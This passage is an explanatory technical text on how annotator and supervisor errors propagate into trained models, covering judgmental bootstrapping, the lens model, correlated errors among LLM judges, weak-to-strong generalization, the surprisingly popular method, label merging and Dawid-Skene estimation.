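Psychologists discovered decades earlier that a model of one person can outperform that person. In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher asks a judge to predict an outcome for many cases, and records the information that the judge had about each case (the cues). The researcher then fits a linear regression to the judge's predictions:

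$$\hat{Y} = a + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_nX_n$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_n$ are the cues and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's estimate of what the judge would predict. The fitting doesn't use the actual outcomes. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, credits the name "bootstrapping" to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who meant that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. The method is unrelated to statistical bootstrapping, which resamples data.

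Around 1970, Lewis Goldberg applied this method to 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using eleven scores from a personality test. According to Armstrong, Goldberg built each clinician's model from 123 patients and tested it on 738 others. The model was more accurate than the clinician in 79% of cases.

Dawes modelled how a committee at the University of Oregon rated 384 applicants for a PhD in psychology, using cues that included test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's undergraduate college. After a year, the model's ratings correlated with the accepted students' success about twice as strongly as the committee's ratings did, though this comparison covered only 19 students. The committee had admitted nobody whom the model placed in the bottom 55%, so using the model to screen applicants could also save work.

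The model has an advantage over the clinician because it always gives the same answer to the same cues. The clinician's occasional lapses have no stable relation to the test scores, so they mostly average out when the regression estimates its few coefficients. Averaging over similar items also reduced the errors in the digit labels, but here all the labels come from one person.

Bootstrapping also seems to reduce large errors in particular. In another study that Armstrong reviews, 13 managers forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year. Models of the managers made errors that were 6.4% smaller on average than the managers' own, and the largest errors were 20% smaller.

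The exact coefficients often matter little. When Dawes and a colleague reanalysed four datasets, formulas that gave every cue equal weight did better than the models of the judges. This suggests that the judges contributed most by knowing which cues matter and in which direction.

### The lens model equation

Bootstrapping discards a judge's inconsistency along with any knowledge that a linear formula can't express. The lens model, from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the two. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with a study in which doctors judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides. A researcher compared their judgments with how long each patient lived.

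The analysis fits two linear regressions to the same cues, which here are features of the slides. One predicts survival and the other predicts the doctor's judgment. Four quantities then determine the doctor's accuracy:

- $R_e$ is the correlation between actual survival and the regression's prediction of it. It shows how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the doctor's judgments and the regression's prediction of them. It shows how consistently the doctor follows a linear rule.
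- $G$ is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It shows how well the doctor's rule matches the best linear rule.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the doctor knows something useful that the linear rules miss.

The doctor's accuracy, $r_a$, is the correlation between judgments and survival:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

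Replacing the doctor with the model makes the rule perfectly consistent, so $R_s$ becomes 1. The second term disappears, and the model's accuracy is $G R_e$.

Suppose $G$ is 0.9, $R_e$ is 0.8, $R_s$ is 0.75 and $C$ is 0. The judge knows a good rule but follows it unevenly, so the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54, while the model's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Suppose $C$ is 0.6 and everything else stays the same. The second term becomes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.66, or about 0.24, so the judge's accuracy rises to 0.78. The model's accuracy stays at 0.72, below the judge's, because the model drops valid knowledge that it cannot express. With these numbers, the judge is more accurate than the model whenever $C$ exceeds about 0.45.

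A positive $C$ can mean that the judge combines cues non-linearly, or that the judge has information the researcher left out. Paul Meehl, who began the comparison of clinicians with formulas in the 1950s, called an extreme case of missing information a "broken leg" cue. A formula for betting on horses might include each horse's past results but not that one of them has just broken a leg, which anyone at the track can see.

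Sometimes a better formula captures what looked like unexpressed knowledge. In a study of bankruptcy predictions that Armstrong discusses, loan officers seemed to be more accurate than models of their judgments, which were more accurate in only 23% of the comparisons. Some of the financial figures were extremely skewed. After Goldberg transformed them and repeated the analysis, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

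A neural network can express far more than a linear regression, so it should lose less of a judge's non-linear knowledge. But a large network can also memorise the judge's lapses, which a linear model removes partly because it is too simple to reproduce them.

Low consistency can therefore reflect knowledge as well as random error. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, relate $1 - R_s^2$ to what other psychologists call occasion noise, the part of random error that varies from day to day for one person. When $R_s$ is 0.75, $1 - R_s^2$ is 44% of the variation in the judge's answers, and some of that is knowledge if $C$ is above zero.

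They also object to treating every stable difference between judges as noise, since people may have good reasons to weigh the same facts differently. These differences are stable enough to recognise. In one study they describe, 40 accounting students each rated 160 imaginary job offers, and researchers worked out how much weight each student gave to each feature of a job. Eleven students later tried to pick out their own weights from all 40 sets, and seven succeeded.

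### How often the model wins

In most studies, judges seem to have little unexpressed knowledge. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results from 259 task settings, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, compared with an estimated 0.64 for their models. On average, $G$ was 0.81, $R_e$ was 0.79, $R_s$ was 0.80 and $C$ was only 0.05. With the other values at these averages, $C$ would have to be about 0.35 for a judge to match the model.

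Experts come much closer than novices to matching their models. Their average $C$ was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Putting each group's averages into the equation gives about 0.48 for an expert and 0.50 for the expert's model, but 0.54 for a novice and 0.67 for the novice's model. The experts' tasks were less predictable, so their lower scores don't mean that they were worse judges. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that models had less of an advantage when judges had to find the cues themselves or had a chance to learn the task.

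These figures are estimates of what would happen if each judge became perfectly consistent. The researchers note that a real test requires checking the model on new cases.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) used a smaller set of 52 tasks and left out studies that gave judges feedback. The model was more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. For the doctors who judged Hodgkin's disease, the change was −0.01, so replacing them with the model would have made almost no difference.

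The gain also depended on what counted as the right answer:

| Standard of accuracy | Tasks | Average gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective outcome, such as bankruptcy or temperature | 33 | 0.08 |
| Test score | 15 | 0.07 |
| Another person's judgment | 4 | 0.03 |

The researchers were surprised by the greater success against objective outcomes, because they expected people to get better feedback, and so make better judgments, on tasks with clear outcomes. The result gives some hope that removing inconsistency brings a model closer to the facts, and not just to other people's opinions. But only four tasks measured success against another person's judgment, and the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from −0.19 to 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

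When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error in 44 of the tasks, they estimated an average gain of 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the same tasks when they corrected only for differences in sample size. The correction also reversed which group had the larger gain. In the main analysis, models improved on novices by 0.12 and on experts by 0.03, while the corrected gains were 0.17 for novices and 0.22 for experts. The direction of the overall result seems reliable, but its size and its relation to expertise depend on the method.

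Averaging several judges removes some of the same inconsistency, so it can leave less for a model to improve. Doherty and colleagues studied 16 insurance managers who predicted which sales agents would succeed, and found that $R_s$ ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 for individual managers but was 0.74 for their average. Modelling the individual managers brought small gains in accuracy, but according to Armstrong, a model of their consensus was no better than combining their forecasts. In other studies, though, Dawes's model beat a committee's average ratings, and when 98 students predicted the grades of new graduate students, most models of individual students beat the students' combined forecast.

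A model can also apply a judge's bad rule more consistently than the judge does. Armstrong found eleven studies that compared bootstrapping models with the judges' own predictions. The models were more accurate in eight and tied in two. In the remaining study, 116 interviewers for the Israeli military rated how likely conscripts were to succeed, and researchers compared the ratings with later disciplinary offences such as desertion. The interviewers gave higher ratings to conscripts who seemed independent, though there is little reason to expect independence to prevent such offences. The models built from their ratings did the same and were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of 0.216 compared with the interviewers' 0.230.

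The earliest example is from 1917, when a researcher named Hughes asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn. Experts used such ratings to predict the size of the crop. They largely agreed, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts all gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

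## Why errors that annotators share are learned

The experts who overrated long ears of corn all made the same mistake, so averaging their ratings would not have removed it. Averaging leaves more error behind when annotators share more of it.

### The limit of averaging

Suppose $n$ annotators estimate a quantity whose true value is $\mu$. Annotator $i$ answers $\mu + b + e_i$, where $b$ is the shared error and $e_i$ is that person's random error, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Their average answer is off by $b + \bar{e}$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the random errors. The square of this is $b^2 + 2b\bar{e} + \bar{e}^2$. The middle term averages out to zero. If the random errors are independent, the last term has an average of $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected squared error is

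$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b = 3$ and $\sigma = 6$, a single annotator has an expected squared error of 45. The error falls to 18 for a panel of four and 10 for a panel of 36, but it stays above 9 however large the panel is. Once $n$ reaches $\sigma^2/b^2$, which is four here, at least half of the expected squared error is shared, so adding more annotators can't reduce the total by more than half.

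A model trained on many labels ends up close to the average of a very large panel, so most of its remaining error is $b^2$. Training can't remove this part because the labels contain only the sum $\mu + b$.

Shared error usually varies between items. The corn experts would have overrated long ears and underrated short ones. Suppose that $b$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ across items. One annotator's total error variance is then $v = \tau^2 + \sigma^2$, and the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of $\rho = \tau^2/v$. The expected squared error of the average becomes

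$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = v \cdot \frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Independent annotators who were each equally inaccurate would have an error of $v$ divided by their number. The correlated panel is therefore worth this many independent annotators:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine annotators whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about two, independent annotators. Adding more annotators with the same correlation can never raise that number above $1/\rho$, which is 2.5. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives an example in which the correlation is only 0.1 and a committee of a thousand counts as about ten independent voters.

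### Condorcet's jury theorem and its reverse

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose that each voter answers a yes/no question correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $p$ is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict. Its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows, because the share of correct votes settles near $p$ and so almost certainly ends up above one half.

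By the same reasoning, if $p$ is below one half, the share of correct votes settles below one half as voters are added, and the majority becomes more likely to be wrong. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

In a real dataset, $p$ differs between items. Aksu proves that a very large group whose members vote independently on each item is wrong on exactly the items where $p$ is below one half. Correlation between voters measures how much $p$ varies but doesn't show whether it ever falls below one half. The two made-up pools in the table have the same average accuracy and correlation.

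| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| How often each annotator is right | 90% on half of the items, 60% on the other half | 80% on nine-tenths of the items, 30% on the rest |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Correlation between annotators' errors | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Most independent votes the pool can be worth | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Accuracy of a very large majority | 100% | 90% |

In pool A, shared difficulty only means that it takes more annotators for the majority to reach the right answer. In pool B, the majority stays wrong on a tenth of the items however many annotators are added. A project therefore needs to know which items most of its annotators get wrong, and average accuracy and correlation don't identify them.

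Repeated answers from one model have the same weakness. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 150 questions from three models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no rule for choosing among those answers could have found the correct one.

### Nine judges worth two votes

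Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the language models on a panel are from one another. The nine models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets that had 100 human labels per item, and Kohli used the majority human label as the reference standard. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses.

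Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges, and put the average into the formula for effective votes. Kohli then used a simulation to estimate how accurate the majority would have been if the judges had made their mistakes independently. The simulation kept each judge's error rates, estimated separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The last row of the table comes from another test on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers and the reference answers are fixed.

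| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The majority vote was 7 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and on three of the four datasets it was less accurate than the best single judge. Identifying that judge required the reference labels, but the comparison shows how little the other eight added. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

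Choosing models from different companies did not make the panel much more independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar mistakes of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. When Kohli asked all nine judges to reason step by step, their errors became more alike, and the full panel fell to the equivalent of 1.94 votes.

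Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and about 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. On the items that every judge got wrong, about half the errors were "contradiction" labels, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

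The first three datasets count an answer as an error if it differs from what most people said, and on contested items that difference may be a matter of opinion. Such differences don't account for the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench doesn't use the majority answer to define errors. The simulation is a rougher guide, because it treats all items in each of its three groups as equally hard. Using ten groups lowers the predicted accuracy on MNLI slightly, but most of the gap remains.

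Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent votes. The comparison favors the human annotators, because their labels came from the same 100 labels that set the reference answer, so the most common human answer was correct by definition. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may make less similar mistakes. But a developer who trained on this panel's merged labels would have trained on many errors that the nine judges shared.

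### Whether a capable model has to copy its supervisor

The discussion so far assumes that the model learns only from the labels. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal from text, so it might identify the right answer even when its supervisor is wrong.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. First they trained the small model on correct labels. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, and they trained a much larger model, the strong student, on its labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered is

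$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that reproduced its supervisor's labels exactly would recover none of it. Because the supervisor is a single model that made all the labels, its mistakes depend on the item and do not cancel out as random errors would.

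The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when their supervisors were close to them in size, but almost nothing when their supervisors were the smallest models. On predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, students usually recovered about 10%.

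The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the two share some wrong answers. On the preference task, students with much weaker supervisors improved at first as they learned the task, then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. The decline began before they had seen all the training examples once.

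The researchers reduced this copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term made little difference on some datasets and made results worse when the supervisor and student were similar in size. The term works only if the student's initial answer is better than the label.

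Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's mistakes may be hard for a pretrained model to fit, but people's mistakes may be easier. A language model is trained on huge amounts of human writing and probably represents what people tend to say well, so it could learn to predict human errors such as raters' liking for assertive answers. The students had also seen human-level answers to many kinds of question during pretraining, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

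### Why students improve, and when they stop

Later research has tried to explain where the improvement comes from. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proved an inequality of the form

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon$$

The misfit is the average gap between the student's answers and the supervisor's, so a student can improve on its supervisor only by answering differently. The remainder $\epsilon$ disappears if the student's answers match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Supervisors trained on different samples of data would make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their answers removes the mistakes that vary. For squared error, this is the same split as $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$. The student loses the accidental part of its supervisor's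 error but keeps any mistake that all those supervisors would have made.

A student can also avoid a supervisor's mistake because it cannot represent that mistake. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for squared error and linear students, including models where only the final layer is trained. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases. The student's error is 3 when the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when it lies inside. The supervisors' accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how good their labels are for training.

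The number of labels also affects whether a student learns its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which the teacher and student have the same capacity and learn by the same rule. The student can still beat the teacher, but only when the number of teacher-made labels is in a certain range. The student learns too little of the task if there are too few labels, and reproduces the teacher's errors as well if there are too many. For some noise levels, there are two separate ranges in which the student beats the teacher.

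The digit experiment differs because each label had a fresh error, so more labels made up for random mistakes. A teacher repeats the errors it has learned on every similar item, so for the student they are shared error. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar practical conclusion from its own bounds, that the weak model needs to be accurate and well calibrated and the strong model should not train on the weak model's labels for too long.

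### When the supervisor relies on a misleading feature

In many collections of photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. A weak model trained on these photographs may rely partly on the background, which would make its labels least reliable for the few photographs of cows on sand. A student model trained on those labels could learn to recognise the animal, or it could learn to rely on the background too.

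Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, found that the answer depends on how common the unusual photographs are at each stage. Let $\ell$ be their share of the teacher's training data, $u$ their share of the photographs that the teacher labels for the student, and $t$ their share of the test set. In the simplest version of their regression model, the teacher and student represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has as many labels as it could use. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

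$$\text{teacher: } k + (t-\ell)^2 D \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + (u-\ell)^2 D$$

Here $k \ge 2$ measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the background is, and $D$ measures how strongly that representation separates usual from unusual photographs. If the student learns from the same mix of photographs as the teacher did, $u = \ell$ and the student's second term is zero. The student then outperforms the teacher and depends less on the background.

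Suppose instead that 40% of the teacher's photographs were unusual, but only 10% of the student's are, and half of the test set's are. With $k = 2$ and $D = 20$, the teacher's error is 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.2 and the student's is 1 + 0.09 × 20 = 2.8. The student is worse than its teacher, and more labels from the same source would not help, because the formula already gives the error for an unlimited supply of labels.

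The researchers then tested pairs of pretrained image models on four datasets, training only the final layer of each. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the type of bird matches the background in 95% of the training photographs. Giving the student more of the mismatched photographs helped when the teacher had learned from balanced data. When the teacher had learned from the original skewed data, the student still outperformed the teacher if its own photographs were equally skewed, but by less as they became more balanced.

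The second result is surprising because developers often collect balanced data to discourage shortcuts. It makes sense if the teacher labels unusual photographs least accurately, since a balanced set contains more of them. Balancing the photographs helps only if their labels are reliable.

Liu and colleagues partly fixed the problem by retraining the student on the examples about which it was most confident, using a loss that penalises strong disagreement with a label less than cross-entropy does. Average accuracy improved for 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and data mixes. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 21% in relative terms. The method does not require knowing which photographs are unusual, but when the bias comes from the teacher, it works partly by dropping unusual photographs from the training set.

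Confidence is a less useful guide when the supervisor gives wrong labels with high confidence. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that when new data differ from the supervisor's training data, these confidently wrong labels can disrupt the student's learning altogether. It also notes that students trained on weak labels usually still perform worse than models trained on correct labels.

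### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three annotators estimate a length as 12, 14 and 16 centimetres. If the true length is 14, their errors are −2, 0 and 2. If it is 10, their errors are 2, 4 and 6. The labels and the differences between them are the same in both cases.

Li and Cai prove a general version of this. If the truth were higher by some amount and every supervisor's error were lower by the same amount, all the labels would be unchanged, so disagreement between supervisors gives no information about the error they share. In one of their examples, two situations produce identical labels even with unlimited data, but one supervisor should get more weight in the first situation and the other should get more in the second. A method that uses only the labels will therefore weight the supervisors wrongly in at least one of the situations.

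The project can settle the question with some correct labels, and it may not need many. For a given level of precision, the number needed to choose the weights grows at most in proportion to the number of supervisors, however complex the student is. A project with no correct labels needs some other kind of information.

### Surprisingly popular answers

People can provide such information by predicting what others will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be in the minority. Their method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that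 gets more votes than people predicted, which here is "no".

They use a simple model to show why votes and confidence are not enough. Imagine that everyone knows roughly how the votes would split if Philadelphia were the capital and how they would split if it were not, but doesn't know which is true. Suppose that 20 out of 21 people would say yes in the first case and two out of three in the second. Before voting, everyone thinks the odds are 7 to 5 in favour of "yes". A person who leans towards yes then has a confidence of

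$$\frac{\frac{7}{12} \cdot \frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12} \cdot \frac{20}{21} + \frac{5}{12} \cdot \frac{2}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

This person's prediction of the yes vote is a weighted average of the two cases, 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 86%. The same calculation for a person who leans towards no gives 71%. For comparison, the table includes a question whose correct answer is yes, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In the model for that question, two in three people would say yes if Columbia were the capital and one in six if it were not, and the starting odds are 2 to 1 against its being the capital.

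| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels, so no rule based only on these could get both right, but people's predictions of the vote distinguish them. In general, people are more likely to say yes when yes is true. Their predictions fall between the two possible yes shares, so if the truth is no, the actual share is the lower one and falls below the average prediction.

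Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of biopsied skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence data, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The artworks show Condorcet's theorem working in reverse, with the majority wrong more often than the average voter. Art professionals know that most pieces sell for less than $30,000, so they guess low when they don't recognise one. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 piece above $30,000, but the majority of the panel had only a 10% chance. Each person sensibly allowed for the rarity of expensive art, but the vote counted that same fact once per person. The surprisingly popular method removed this bias by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed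 for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

The improvement would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset, because the researchers chose many of their questions to be misleading. The capitals test named the largest city in each state, and they selected the general knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. When the majority is wrong less often, the method has fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts that it could overturn by mistake.

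The method's main assumption is that people understand how others would answer in each case. Someone who knows about Harrisburg can guess that many others don't. Non-experts looking at the sidewinder photograph would have no such knowledge. If nobody in the pool can tell the two snakes apart or suspects that the picture is deceptive, their predictions can't correct the vote. The method finds the answer that best fits the pool's evidence, which can still be wrong if that evidence is poor.

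People also have to make a real attempt to predict the vote. The method can still work if they take some shortcuts, such as predicting the vote only for the answer they think is true. But if everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer. Something close to this happened when workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk answered the general knowledge questions. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, and errors fell by only 14%, compared with 48% for the state capitals.

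Most existing datasets contain no such predictions, so a project would have to ask every annotator a second question about each item. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tries to avoid this with language models by calculating the expected answers from how often one model's answer occurs with another's. It reports that the surprisingly popular method then did worse than a majority vote, and proposes an inverted version instead. Expected answers calculated this way reflect how the models usually agree, whereas a person who knows about Harrisburg can tell that this particular question will fool other people.

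## Merging labels before training or keeping each annotator's

Projects rarely ask annotators to predict each other's labels, but the projects usually know which annotator gave each label, at least until they merge the labels. Cheng and colleagues say that ImageNet's creators no longer have the individual labels.

A developer who merges the phone review's ten ratings before training uses one label, the 1 that six annotators chose. A developer who keeps every rating trains on six 1s and four 5s. If the developer also records who gave each rating, they can estimate how reliable each annotator is and give the 5s less weight if they come from people who are often wrong.

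### What merging costs

Cheng and colleagues calculated the cost of merging in a simplified setting, with $n$ items and $m$ yes/no labels for each. All annotators label independently, and each says "yes" to an item with probability

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

Here $x$ and $\theta$ are vectors of the item's features and their weights. The direction of $\theta$ sets the boundary between items more likely to be labeled "yes" and those more likely to be labeled "no". Its length sets how quickly annotators become unanimous as items get further from that boundary, so a model whose $\theta$ is too long is overconfident.

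The researchers compared a logistic regression fitted to all $nm$ labels with one fitted to the $n$ majority labels. The table gives their results, without constants, for many items with normally distributed features.

| | All labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimated boundary | $1/(nm)$ | $1/(n\sqrt{m})$ |
| Length of $\theta$ compared with the true length | 1 | $\sqrt{m}$ |

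Given enough items, a model can learn the right boundary from either merged labels or each annotator's separate labels. But with 25 labels per item, a developer who merges them needs roughly five times as many items to locate the boundary equally well.

Merging labels is wasteful because only contested items carry much information about where the boundary lies, and a majority vote makes most of them look almost uncontested. If 70% of annotators would say "yes" to an item, the majority vote of 25 annotators is "yes" about 98% of the time. With $m$ annotators per item, the vote stays uncertain only when the share who would say "yes" is within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of one half, which is true of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the dataset.

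The same effect inflates the model's confidence. When 60% of annotators would say "yes", the majority of a panel of 25 says "yes" about 85% of the time, and a model trained on majority labels learns to output something close to 85%. This figure is a reasonable forecast of another such panel's majority vote, but it greatly overstates how much individual annotators agree. Larger panels make the distortion worse. Cheng and colleagues prove that different underlying probabilities can produce exactly the same majority labels, so the distortion can't be corrected from the merged file alone. Correcting it requires knowing how many people voted and the shape of the probability curve.

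How much merging loses also depends on the dataset. It loses little when most items have a nearly even chance of getting either label, and more on easier datasets. On very easy ones, the majority labels can become perfectly separable. Logistic regression then has no best fit, because making its predictions more confident always lowers the training loss.

### When the formula is wrong

Keeping every label has this advantage only if the formula describes the annotators correctly. If their real probability curve has a different shape, the variance of the boundary soon levels off at around $1/n$ as labels per item increase, because the mismatch adds an error to each item that more labels on that item cannot average out. With majority labels, the variance still falls as $1/(n\sqrt{m})$. Only items near the boundary matter after a vote, and any smooth curve is nearly straight there, so its shape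 elsewhere makes little difference.

Merging is therefore a sensible precaution for a project that can't model its annotators well. It protects against a wrong curve, but the theory assumes that all annotators share the correct boundary, so merging doesn't protect against a wrong one.

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 crowd labels each. Models trained on all labels had lower error and better calibration than models trained on majority labels. They counted an error whenever a model's answer differed from an individual annotator's label on a new photograph, so the result shows that training on all labels made models better at predicting annotators' labels, but not necessarily at identifying the birds.

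On CIFAR-10H, keeping all the labels made little difference, since annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, but it helped on the 441 images where agreement was 90% or less. In a third test, the researchers used a trained network to simulate annotators for the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, so they knew the right answers and the formula was correct by design. Training on all labels beat two algorithms that estimate each annotator's reliability, which in turn beat majority voting.

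### Estimating reliability without the answers

One of those two algorithms comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. The method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the error rates.

Suppose five annotators label seven items:

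| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The starting guess is that the majority is always right. By that standard, A and B are each right on six of the seven items (86%), and C, D and E are each right on five (71%).

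The next step uses these rates to weight the votes. Someone who is right six times in seven is six times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no. For someone who is right five times in seven, the ratio is 2.5. On item 7, the two "yes" votes therefore have a combined weight of 6 × 6 = 36, and the three "no" votes have a combined weight of 2.5³, or about 15.6. If both answers were equally likely before the votes, the probability of "yes" is 36/(36 + 15.6), or about 70%, even though most of the annotators said "no".

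This changes the accuracy estimates, because A and B now get 70% of the credit for item 7. The new estimates change the weights again, and the process repeats until both stop changing.

| Round | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C, D and E | Probability that item 7 is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 71% | 70% |
| 2 | 95% | 61% | 99% |
| Final | 100% | 57% | 100% |

This example gives each annotator a single accuracy. The full model gives each one a table of error rates, where $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and annotator $j$ gave the item the label $y_j$, then

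$$P(\text{truth is } k \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

The table of errors can also correct an annotator's consistent mistake, such as labelling every digit one too high, because the other annotators' labels show the shift.

Seven items are too few to show that A and B never make mistakes. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that the standard algorithm often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption about every annotator. The default assumption is roughly equivalent to having already seen each person label eight items of each class and get 60% right.

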